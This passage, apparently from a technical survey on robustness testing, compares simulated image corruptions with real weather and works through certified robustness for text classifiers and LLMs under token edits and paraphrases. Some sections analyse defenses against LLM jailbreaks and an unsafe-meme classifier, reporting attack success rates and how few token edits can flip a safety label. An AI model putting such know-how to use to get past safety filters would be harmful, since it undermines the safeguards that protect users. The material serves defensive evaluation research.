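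Consecutive video frames were a partial exception to the lack of transfer. In these tests, a model got credit for a frame only if it was also right on the neighbouring frames, up to ten on either side, which look much the same to people. Models trained to resist small pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. But this training also lowers overall accuracy. For one common network design, the attack-trained versions scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on these tests than the same network without the training. Their accuracy dropped less between frames mainly because it was lower to begin with.

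### Road scenes

Five years later, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, gave a more favourable answer. They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All had trained on Cityscapes, which contains street photographs taken in ordinary weather. The researchers applied the 15 standard corruptions to Cityscapes images at the middle severity, then compared each network's score on these images with its score on ACDC, which contains real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

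| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated snow predicted the networks' scores best, even though it doesn't look much like real snow to a person. Simulated frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the scene, predicted scores on real fog better than simulated fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

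These figures are uncertain because Agnihotri and colleagues list only about 26 networks for these streets. With 26 networks, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.94, and one of 0.35 has an interval from just below 0 to 0.65. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the networks are variants of one another. The results for fog and night are good reasons to keep photographing real bad weather, although Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the strong average correlation makes this unnecessary.

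### Why both studies can be right

Taori and colleagues tested classifiers that give one label to a whole image, while Agnihotri and colleagues tested networks that label each pixel. The shifts in the two studies differ even more. ACDC contains real snow, whereas ImageNetV2 contains no particular weather or damage, only new photographs collected in much the same way as the old ones. There is no obvious reason why resistance to simulated snow should help with ImageNetV2.

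The measures differ as well. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, without subtracting what one would expect from a network's score in good weather. Raw scores can agree simply because some networks are better at everything. Suppose the networks' scores in good weather vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each bad-weather score, simulated or real, equals the good-weather score minus a fixed drop, plus independent variation of 2.8 points. The correlation between the simulated and the real scores is then

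5² / (5² + 2.8²) = 0.76,

although the simulation reveals nothing about real weather that the good-weather score didn't already show. Effective robustness would remove the shared part and leave a correlation of zero. This doesn't prove that general quality explains the road-scene result, and it would not easily explain why snow did so much better than fog. But it shows that a raw correlation of 0.76 and an adjusted one near zero can describe the same networks.

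The right measure depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to pick the best of several networks for snowy roads can use the raw correlation, because it doesn't matter why that network performs best. Someone who wants to know whether a new training method adds robustness needs the adjusted measure.

A guarantee about failures requires the simulated failure rate to be at the right level, which neither correlation establishes. If every network scored 20 points lower in real snow than in simulated snow, the correlation would be 1, but the simulated failure rate would be far too low. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) accepts this limit for systems that track a moving camera's position, where one early error can spoil all later estimates. It judges simulations by whether systems fail in similar ways and rank in the same order as in real conditions, and doesn't expect the errors themselves to match.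 This standard is enough to benchmark systems, but not to bound their failure rates.

### Noise that models have already seen

A corruption can also lose its value as a test when models are trained on images that contain it. Most of the models in the 2020 study were trained on ImageNet's curated photographs, so blur and noise were new to them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of images scraped from the web, and easily found pictures that resembled those in ImageNet-C. A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because its training data included similar images.

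One benchmark uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers or changing its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Web-trained models that all did well on ImageNet-C differed widely in accuracy on these images. After training on the same distortions, one model's accuracy on the sticker images rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so the distorted objects were still recognizable.

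Nineteen people then sorted distorted images into 16 classes in a laboratory, giving 11,400 answers. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, and by a wide margin on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. People did better than every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which rebuilds the image from bent vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on distorted images. But the models didn't make the same mistakes as people, so human performance is a poor guide to which images a model will get wrong.

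Having seen blur in training doesn't undermine a guarantee about a model's performance on blur. Deployed cameras produce blur, and a model that learned to handle it in training is better suited to them. Prior exposure is a problem when the model's score on blur is used as evidence about conditions nobody has simulated. Performance on the LAION-C distortions is better evidence about those conditions, but no camera produces these distortions, so the failure rate on one of them, such as mosaics, doesn't measure how often a deployed model will fail.

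### Checking a simulation against real photographs

The correlations in both studies vary so much between conditions that an engineer should test each simulation separately. The first step is to list the conditions the guarantee has to cover and collect a labelled sample of real photographs for each, taken on several days and in several places, with a few hundred photographs being enough to start with.

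The next step is to match the severity of the simulated corruptions to real conditions. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that count people in crowds, compares its simulated rain and snow with labelled photographs of real weather. Each severity level has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This keeps the simulation realistic but leaves out the heaviest tenth of the weather, where many failures may occur. For a guarantee, it is better to sample severities as often as they occur in the real photographs, including the extremes.

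The engineer then runs a range of models on the real and the simulated images and computes the correlation for each condition, both for raw scores and after subtracting the trend with good-weather accuracy. Ten models are too few, because an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.95. With 30 models, the interval is 0.62 to 0.90. For the system that will actually be deployed, the engineer also compares the two failure rates directly. In a hypothetical check for a roadside camera, with 400 real photographs per condition, the results might be:

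| Condition | Correlation across 30 models | Failures, real | Failures, simulated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.85 | 6% | 5% | Keep the simulation |
| Rain | 0.82 | 9% | 3% | Adjust it and test again on new photographs |
| Fog | 0.35 | 12% | 5% | Drop it and use real photographs |

The rain simulation ranks models well but is too easy. The fog simulation ranks them poorly and its difficulty is also wrong, so the guarantee for fog has to rest on the real photographs alone. With 48 failures in 400 independent photographs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 15%, and only more photographs can tighten it.

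A simulation may predict performance on real images for the wrong reason. *CrowdCC* found a correlation of 0.94 between models' results under lens flare and under haze, but kept both tests because similar results don't imply the same cause of failure. Simulated frost might likewise predict performance in real fog for today's networks but not for a network trained on frost. Similarly, Taori and colleagues found that scores under brightness changes and blur were among the better predictors of scores on new photographs, yet models trained on those corruptions improved little on the new photographs. The engineer should therefore keep the test simulation out of training, or recheck its predictions against real images after every change to the training data.

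A simulation that passes the check can add snow to any street in the stated set, including streets that nobody has photographed in winter. This is useful for a smoothed guarantee, which depends on the worst base image. But the check compares averages, and 400 photographs cannot confirm the simulated failure rate for each street. Someone should photograph the streets with the highest simulated failure rates when it snows.

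## Token edits in text

A word can't change by a small amount, as snowfall can. Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, each identified by its number in a fixed vocabulary. The order of these numbers has no meaning, so adding 1 to a token's number gives an unrelated token.

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one can add Gaussian noise to those numbers. But people who alter a text change its words, and a single new word can move the embedding a long way. Text-CRS is a framework that adds noise to embeddings, and according to *CERT-ED* (2024), its certificates don't cover even one unrestricted word edit in texts of more than two words.

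Most perturbation models for text count changes instead of measuring their size. The noise can mask a token (hide it behind a placeholder), delete it, replace it or insert a new one. The noise strength is the share of tokens it affects.

### Two ways to count edits

The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Deleting "not" from "do not send the report today" gives an edit distance of 1. To compute the Hamming distance, we add a blank at the end of the shorter text, and then five of the six positions differ because every word after the deletion has moved.

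Hamming distance suits errors that leave the rest of the text in place, such as a misread digit in a serial number or the word "fifteen" transcribed as "fifty" by a speech recognizer. Edit distance also handles dropped letters, doubled letters, missing words, and words that a scanner splits or joins. Two swapped letters, as in "teh", count as two edits under either measure.

The number of edits also depends on whether the unit is a character, a word or a token. Leaving out the space in "thank you" is one character edit but two word edits, since one word changes and the other disappears. A one-letter typo can split a familiar word into several tokens and so count as several token edits. It counts as only one edit if the units are the words between spaces.

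If the allowed edits go in only one direction, the certificate has to cover the reverse edits, because the operator sees the altered text and wants to know whether the original would have received the same answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explains that if someone may have inserted words, the certificate must cover deleting them. Full edit distance doesn't need this adjustment because it allows both insertions and deletions.

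### The certificate for random retention

Random retention keeps k of a text's N tokens, chosen at random, and masks the others. As with images, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over many copies masked this way.

Suppose someone replaces r tokens. Whenever the noise masks all r of them, the copy is identical to one made from the original text, so the base classifier gives the same answer. The probability of this is

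ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. In the remaining cases, at least one edited token is visible, and the worst possible classifier gets all of them wrong. If the top answer had probability p on the original text, it therefore has at least p − (1 − ρ) on the edited one. It still wins the vote if that is above 1/2, which means

p > 3/2 − ρ.

For a text of 50 tokens with 10 kept, the condition works out as follows:

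| Edited tokens r | Chance ρ that none of them survives | Top-answer probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | above 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.637 | above 0.863 |
| 3 | 0.504 | above 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.397 | above 1.103, which is impossible |

Certifying three edits is barely possible. To show with 99.9% confidence that the probability is above 0.996, a tester needs about 1,700 masked copies that all get the same answer. No amount of sampling can certify four edits. A better proof that used only the vote counts wouldn't help, because some classifier does fail whenever an edited token is visible.

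The number of certifiable edits depends mainly on the share of tokens kept, since ρ has to stay above 1/2. In a long text, keeping 10% of the tokens allows at most six edits, keeping 5% allows at most 13, and keeping half allows none. A classifier given only a tenth of the words will often make mistakes, so the operator gives up accuracy for a larger radius.

The same inequality gives a smoothed guarantee over a set of texts. In the example, if a spam filter is right on 99% of the masked copies of one message, it's right on at least 79% of the masked copies of any message that differs from the original in one token. For two edited tokens, the lower bound is 62.7%.

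Retention is also useful outside ordinary classification. *RobustMask* (2025) masks words in documents that a search engine ranks, to certify that an edited document can't rise into the top K results. It allows any substitute word, whereas some earlier certificates assumed a fixed list.

### Three trillion strings and one rewording

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 trillion ways to replace exactly two words in a 50-word text (1,225 pairs of positions, with 49,999 possible new words at each position). A two-edit certificate covers all of these, but nearly all of them are meaningless strings that no customer, typist or scanner would produce.

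The same certificate does not cover changes that people make all the time. "The refund has not reached my account yet" and "I am still waiting for my money back" make much the same complaint, but they are seven word edits apart. The certificate in the 50-token example can't cover a change of that size at any vote share.

Texts that are only a few edits apart can also need different answers. Deleting "not" from "do not send the report today" is one edit, and it reverses the instruction. A system that decides whether to send the report should then change its answer, but one that sorts messages by topic should not. A guarantee's designer therefore has to check for each task that the allowed edits preserve the correct answer.

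### Deleting words to cover every kind of edit

Masking keeps every token's position, so its certificate covers only replacements. Deletion noise also covers insertions and deletions, because deleting words from texts of different lengths can leave the same text. Suppose the noise deletes each word independently with probability q, and the top answer has probability p on the original text.

If someone inserts r words, the noise deletes all of them with probability qʳ, leaving a noisy copy of the original, so the top answer keeps a probability of at least qʳp. If someone replaces r words, the retention argument applies with ρ = qʳ. If someone removes r words, the edited text behaves as the original does when the noise deletes those same words, so the top answer keeps a probability of at least 1 − (1 − p)/qʳ.

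With q = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the top answer has a probability of at least 72.2% after three insertions, 71.9% after three replacements and 98.6% after three removals. The guarantee holds for at most six insertions or six replacements, because 0.9⁷ is below 1/2.

*CERT-ED* uses a fixed deletion rate of this kind. On AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applied the method to RoBERTa, a fairly small language model. The method certified 89.3% of the texts against one edit, 61.8% against three and 14.6% against five.

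To save compute, the same paper also tries a check that replaces the certification votes with a single run of the model. Its guarantee is an average over future inputs: the check will approve an answer flipped by an edit for at most 5% of them. The check approved 70.7% of the texts for one inserted word but only 4.5% for five. Because 4.5% is below the 5% limit, the guarantee for five insertions would hold even if every approval were wrong.

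A fixed deletion rate doesn't suit both long and short texts, because deleting 90% of the words leaves 100 words of a 1,000-word email but only three of a 30-word note. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts so that roughly the same number of words remains. On a dataset where this number is 23, the method deletes 97.7% of a 1,000-word email, and the guarantee can cover up to 29 word replacements, compared with six at the 90% rate. The proof is harder than for a fixed rate because inserting or removing a word also changes the deletion rate. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep from each text in a group.

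Huang and colleagues tested both versions on four datasets, using 4,000 noisy copies per certificate. In the averages below, a wrongly classified text counts as zero edits.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with AdaptDel | Edits certified, fixed 90% rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews, five ratings) | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
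| IMDB (film reviews, two ratings) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

The fixed-rate method was already close to its limit of six edits on spam, so only a higher deletion rate could do much better. Spam messages can probably still be classified at that rate because many of their words indicate the same label. On Yelp, a few words may separate a three-star review from a four-star one, and the average certificate covers less than one edit.

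Huang and colleagues also count the texts each certificate covers. On SpamAssassin, the median rose from about 10³⁹ with the fixed rate to about 10⁷³ with AdaptDel+. The count is a fair way to compare methods that allow different kinds of edit, but it is a poor measure of robustness to realistic changes, since almost all of these texts are nonsense. The researchers themselves call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

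### Filling the gaps with synonyms

A text with most of its words missing is hard to classify, so some methods fill the gaps before the model reads it. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to shorten the text to its most important words. It then fills the gaps in the noisy copies with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources, groups the copies by meaning, and takes the vote only within the largest group.

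Tests of the method used ChatGPT-3.5 and 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 1,000 noisy copies per example. The average reported radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 (short film reviews), 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). With plain masking, the averages were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 words respectively.

These figures are estimates, not proved bounds, for two reasons. First, the proof requires the filled-in words to depend only on the visible words, but a synonym depends on the hidden word. If someone changes "thoughtful" to "rude", the noise may replace "rude" with "impolite", so the edit still affects the copy. SelfDenoise, an earlier method, has a language model fill the gaps from the visible words, which is compatible with the proof. It averaged 3.08 words on AG News but took about 6.8 times as long.

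The other reason is that Wang and colleagues reduce the possible loss of votes by a factor γ, which is meant to reflect how often a visible edit changes the model's answer. They approximate γ by assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether an edited position is visible. This may be reasonable for random slips, but someone who tampers with a text would choose the words that most affect the answer.

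The initial shortening also limits what the radius means, because the radius counts edits to the shortened text. An edit to the full text could change which words the language model selects.

On the mathematics problems, the stated certificate also covers edits that change the right answer, such as replacing "three apples" with "four apples".

### Noise on only part of the input

An operator's software often writes part of a prompt, such as the standing instructions and the markers between turns. That part doesn't need added noise if nobody else can edit it. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep the fixed part intact and hide a random subset of the user's tokens (the "semantic tokens"). They also train the model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, to recognize harmful requests from incomplete text.

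The success rate of one strong attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when 70% of the user's tokens were kept. This is useful evidence about that attack. The paper also reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens, which its proof doesn't support.

The proof requires the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers to exceed 2(1 − ρ), which for two answers is the same condition as in the retention example. But the theorem states the requirement as 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. When the noise keeps 70% of the tokens, it hides a single edited token 30% of the time, so the required gap is 1.4. No gap can exceed 1, so the proof certifies no edits at that retention rate. Keeping 10% of the tokens would allow at most six edits, whereas Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. Even the theorem as printed would allow at most seven edits at 70% retention with the 100,000 noisy copies they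 used.

Some inputs combine text with an image, and someone might alter both. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee that the answer will stay the same when both change. If a text edit and an image change could each cut the top answer's share of the vote from 90% to 60%, neither change alone would alter the answer, but both together might.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate for images and text in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They add Gaussian noise to the image and replace random tokens in the text, then find the worst classifier consistent with the vote on the combined noise. They test the certificate on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels pairs of text and image as safe or unsafe, using 400 internet memes whose text and image are each harmless alone but unsafe together.

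When text could change only by appending tokens, the joint method certified an average of 3.07 tokens. With one appended token allowed, it also certified an image radius of 3.76. Separate methods reached 3.26 tokens and a radius of 3.99. When any token could change, the joint method's average fell to 0.33 tokens. These averages cover only about 100 memes for which at least one method certified something.

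The difference arises partly because the system needs to add noise only at the end of the text to certify against appended tokens. Replacing a quarter of the tokens there left 94.9% of the unsafe memes correctly labelled, while replacing a quarter of all the tokens left 32.4%.

The radii also depend on an unusual voting rule. The system labels a meme unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies look unsafe, instead of more than half. For image noise alone, this adds about 3.9σ to the radius. But at the edge of the certified region, a system that draws 10,000 copies has about a 63% chance of getting no unsafe votes and missing the meme. The rule also makes false alarms more likely, since a harmless meme is labeled unsafe if one noisy copy in 20,000 looks unsafe.

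Delattre and colleagues attribute the low figure for free edits to the task, in which one or two tokens can change the decision. In one meme, the caption reads "Look how many people love you". Changing "love" to "hate" can flip the label, as it should if the edit makes the meme harmless.

### Where token noise is a fair model

Typing, scanning and speech recognition produce known kinds of token edits that people can count, and a perturbation model for these errors should imitate them. Heavy masking or deletion, such as removing 90% of a message's words, does not resemble these errors. The operator adds it as noise to obtain a certificate, which then covers ordinary errors if there are few enough of them.

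Edit counts also suit small tampering, if something enforces the limit. For example, a form might let outsiders fill in only a five-token name field before a model reads the whole page. A certificate for five changed tokens in that field covers everything they can enter. Someone who writes the entire message has no such limit, so certifying a filter around one harmful request gives no guarantee about a request they word differently from the start.

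To count the edits in real texts, an engineer needs pairs of texts that show what the model received and what the writer meant. The search logs described earlier supply some pairs. For scans and speech, people can transcribe a random sample. The engineer should collect the received text at the point where the model reads it, because automatic correction removes some errors and adds others.

Some pairs reflect a change of mind rather than an error, as when a user searches for flights to Rome and then for flights to Milan. A person should check a sample of the pairs to estimate how many are of this kind. For the rest, a program can find the shortest series of edits that turns one text into the other. The engineer then counts replacements, insertions and deletions separately and records which words or letters replaced which.

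Choosing a radius requires knowing how error rates vary between writers as well as the average rate. Suppose a sample of 20,000 words contains 400 word edits, a rate of 2%. If every writer made errors independently at that rate, about 1.8% of 50-word messages would have more than three edits and fall outside a three-edit certificate. But if a tenth of the writers made errors in 10% of their words and the others in about 1.1%, the overall rate would still be 2%, while nearly 8% of messages would fall outside the certificate, including three in four of those from the error-prone writers.

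A simulation should therefore first draw an error rate for the writer, then draw individual errors from the replacements found in the logs. Drawing replacements uniformly from a 50,000-word vocabulary would almost never turn "from" into "form".

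## Paraphrases and other changes that keep the meaning

If we define noise by meaning, the perturbed versions of a text are other texts that mean the same thing, or at least call for the same answer. The two complaints about a late refund in the previous section are then close, even though they are seven word edits apart.

Paraphrases are the most common changes that keep the meaning. Others change the layout (a list instead of a paragraph) or the tone (a polite request instead of a blunt one), or add irrelevant context, such as a sentence about a customer's holiday. Round-trip translation uses a program to translate the text into another language and back. This takes little effort, but it can lose information. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so translating a medical note into Finnish and back can change the patient from female to male.

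### Rewriting and filtering

In practice, a language model (the generator) rewrites the text, and a filter discards rewrites that seem to have changed its meaning. Write G(x′ | x) for the probability that the generator turns x into x′, and let A(x, x′) be 1 if the filter accepts the result and 0 otherwise. The perturbation model is then

P(x′ | x) = G(x′ | x) · A(x, x′) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of rewrites of x that the filter accepts. This is the remedy Spielman and Teng proposed for graphs, with an imperfect filter in place of an exact test.

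In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied fairly strict checks to paraphrased questions. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question, using prompts to change its structure or tone. A program discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked that each version followed from the other.

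The generator's temperature, which controls how random its output is, roughly sets the strength of the noise. At temperature 0, a generator gives nearly the same rewrite every time, so 3,000 draws may test only one sentence.

### Whose wording the generator produces

This procedure uses no data on how people write. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrase test questions freely, then sorted the paraphrases by type. Most were more formal versions or synonym swaps, and very few changed only the prepositions. The sorting was rough, but it suggests that free paraphrasing leaves out some ordinary variation. The two models also differed. When asked for African American English, DeepSeek changed 22% of the tokens and GPT-4o changed 5%.

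The filter can narrow the distribution further. To reject unnatural sentences, Chataigner and colleagues measured how unlikely each rewrite was according to a small language model. This check worked badly for African American English, perhaps because the model was biased against the dialect. A test that uses such a filter could exclude people who write in that dialect.

A model used to generate paraphrases may refuse to rewrite some texts. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the generator refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, typically because of explicit language. So few refusals hardly matter for a general benchmark, but a test of how a system handles harmful requests could lose many of its base inputs.

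A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of generator can matter. A model sorts customer messages by topic, and its failure rate depends on how someone has reworded the message:

| Type of rewording | Model's failure rate | Share from generator A | Share from generator B | Share from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More formal | 0.5% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Synonyms | 1% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
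| Casual and short | 4% | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| Irrelevant context added | 10% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.8%** | **3.6%** | **4.4%** |

The same model fails 4.5 times as often on rewrites from generator B as on rewrites from generator A. A tester who draws 3,000 rewrites from A and sees 24 failures gets a 95% upper bound of about 1.1% on the failure rate. That bound is valid for rewrites from A, but the model fails on 4.4% of the users' own rewordings.

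Two generators that follow the same detailed instructions may differ much less. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, gave a generator a fixed list of transformations and counted the problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewording. Changing the models that checked the rewordings and scored the answers lowered the average from 45.9% to 36.2% of all problems. Then changing the generator lowered it to 34.5%. The instructions, the checks on the rewordings and the scoring are therefore as much a part of the perturbation model as the generator.

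*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tests whether models can pick out a book's original text from among paraphrases. When two other models wrote the paraphrases, every tested model scored at least as high as it had with the original paraphrasing model, and the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. Rankings may therefore hold even when changing the paraphrasing model changes the scores.

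### A bound for one generator or a proof for every paraphrase

The binomial method gives an upper bound on the failure probability under a fixed generator and filter. It requires no theory of meaning, but it gives no information about wordings that the generator never produces.

A proof covering every paraphrase would have to show that

f(x′) = y for every x′ in M(x),

where M(x) is the set of all texts that mean the same as x. For token edits, a program can check whether a text belongs to the set by counting. Nobody has a formal definition of M(x) for ordinary language. The argument about aligned distances suggests why, since an exact test could replace the classifier.

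Randomized smoothing doesn't solve this problem, because its proof depends on how much the noise around one input overlaps with the noise around another. For masking, the overlap can be calculated by counting the hidden tokens, but no comparable formula exists for the paraphrases a language model generates from two versions of a complaint.

A provable guarantee about paraphrases covers only a finite list of them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a certificate for yes-or-no decisions that counts how many paraphrases on a declared list get the same answer. In its experiment, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases for each of 209 questions, and three models checked them. The certificate would not cover a 26th paraphrase. Synonym certificates have the same limit, since they cover only the synonyms in a fixed dictionary.

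### How often harmless rewording changes answers

Paraphrasing questions usually changes a model's average accuracy by a few points. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems, and average accuracy over paraphrases stayed within 7.3 points of accuracy on the original wording. Individual answers were less stable. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded and 89.7% on average across wordings, but for 15% of the problems it was right on some wordings and wrong on others.

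Overall accuracy can hide this instability because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, had the same accuracy on a set of factual questions whether Faghih and colleagues scored its original answers or the majority result across wordings, but the two differed on 23% of the questions. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were more stable, though not completely stable.

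Thakur and colleagues report much larger effects. Across eight models and three benchmarks, the share of problems solved in at least one wording exceeded the share solved in every wording by an average of 74.7 points. Phi-4, for example, solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording but only 38.2% in every wording. These figures depend heavily on the number of rewordings, which averaged about 20, so the 38.2% is not the accuracy a user would see. If a model failed independently on just 4.4% of rewordings, 20 rewordings per problem would be enough to reduce 93.4% to 38%.

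Some of the rewordings are also questionable. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions caused the largest loss, 48.9% of correct answers. In the paper's example, a problem about the thickness of four books is broken up this way, and Phi-4 replies that it lacks information. The paper prints only a shortened version of the reworded problem, which contains none of the measurements. If the full version lacked them too, Phi-4 was right and the filter should have rejected the rewording. The list of transformations also includes removing content and adding ambiguity. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the filter.

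Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Brittlebench*, comparing several kinds of change on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points. Typos, split words and similar changes lowered it by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, and both models have since been superseded. The open models were also robust to paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's rewriting may make questions easier by standardizing the language. If so, model-generated paraphrases are a milder test than users' own wording.

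Careful studies sometimes find no effect of paraphrasing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies decisions where protecting someone conflicts with other consequences. It used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite each of 285 prompts once. Two judges checked each rewrite for meaning, constraints, naturalness and a real change in wording, and 262 pairs remained after these checks. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift. The paper limits this result to the rewrites tested.

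Scoring can also make models seem more sensitive to wording than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when they were worded differently. Using a language model to score the answers reduced the variation substantially. But rigid scoring doesn't explain the drops that Romanou and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, because the models only had to give a letter.

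Averages can also hide opposite effects of different rewordings. Chataigner and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, lost nearly 12% of its accuracy on abstract algebra when sentences switched between active and passive voice, but gained 5.6% on econometrics when synonyms replaced some words. Free paraphrasing, which mixes these types of rewording, hid such differences. Each subject has few questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

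### The systematic shift under neutral changes

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (May 2026) examined why random changes that preserve meaning cause errors. They tested the base versions of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on classification tasks. They altered the format, for example by turning "Option 1:" into "Option i.", or inserted invisible characters, markup or typos, but did not test paraphrases.

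For a given answer, let M(x) be the model's score on the clean prompt and M(x + δ) its score after a random change. If the changes only scattered the scores around the clean value, the average difference

E[M(x + δ) − M(x)]

would be zero. In these models it often wasn't. Zhou and colleagues call the difference perturbation-induced bias. One of their bounds on how far a score can move is

ε = C + √(Vm/φ),

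where C is the largest average shift over m prompts, V bounds the variance of the shift and φ is the permitted probability of failure. Even if V is tiny, ε cannot fall below C.

Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0 on a clean prompt, and the noise lowers this lead by 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the model is wrong on about 84% of the noisy prompts. Adding 1.5 back to that answer's score cuts the error rate to 2.3%. But if the correction also applies to clean prompts where another answer is right and leads it by 1.0, the model will get those wrong.

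Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a correction that varies with the prompt, using a linear regression on pairs of clean and altered prompts. It needs no correct labels and adds almost nothing to the running time. Before the correction, the format changes had lowered balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) by 17% to 26% of its clean value, depending on the model, and the other changes had lowered it by 3% to 27%. On average, the correction recovered between 20% and 93% of the loss, but it lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 1% to 16% of its original value.

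The tasks were chosen because they were fragile. Each had to show a drop of more than 1% under the changes and have at least 70% balanced accuracy on clean prompts. In a wider set of 24 tasks for Llama, format changes raised accuracy on eight.

The correction also raised the number of certificates. An example gets one if the right answer's lead is large enough to keep the failure probability under random changes below 10%. From the share of certified examples, the method derives a lower bound on accuracy for new examples under the same changes:

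| Changes and model | Examples certified, before | After | Guaranteed accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, Llama | 7.9% | 17.4% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| Format, Olmo | 8.9% | 36.4% | 3.7% | 22.9% |
| Format, Qwen | 9.4% | 55.7% | 2.0% | 37.9% |
| Text, Llama | 20.7% | 29.5% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Text, Olmo | 8.8% | 13.5% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Text, Qwen | 32.4% | 63.8% | 19.0% | 42.8% |

These are the results from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance of the shift. A version that uses only its range certified fewer examples. The guaranteed accuracy is

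(1 − φ) · max(0, s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))),

where s of m sampled examples have certificates, φ is 10% and the confidence is 1 − ψ, here 95%. With 70 examples, this formula could not exceed 75% even if every example had a certificate. The proof also treats the range of the shifts as known, whereas Zhou and colleagues estimated it from half of the altered prompts. On the other half, the models got nearly all altered versions of certified examples right.

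### Whether the rewrites keep the meaning

Early attacks on text classifiers often changed what the text meant. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) studied two programs that swapped words for supposed synonyms until a classifier failed. One replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a description of a film. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. With stricter limits on the swaps, the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

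Other studies found the same problem. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) concluded that attack methods partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the original sentence. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered texts but only 71.9% of altered ones. However, these attack methods search for changes that make a model fail, so random rewriting should keep the meaning more often.

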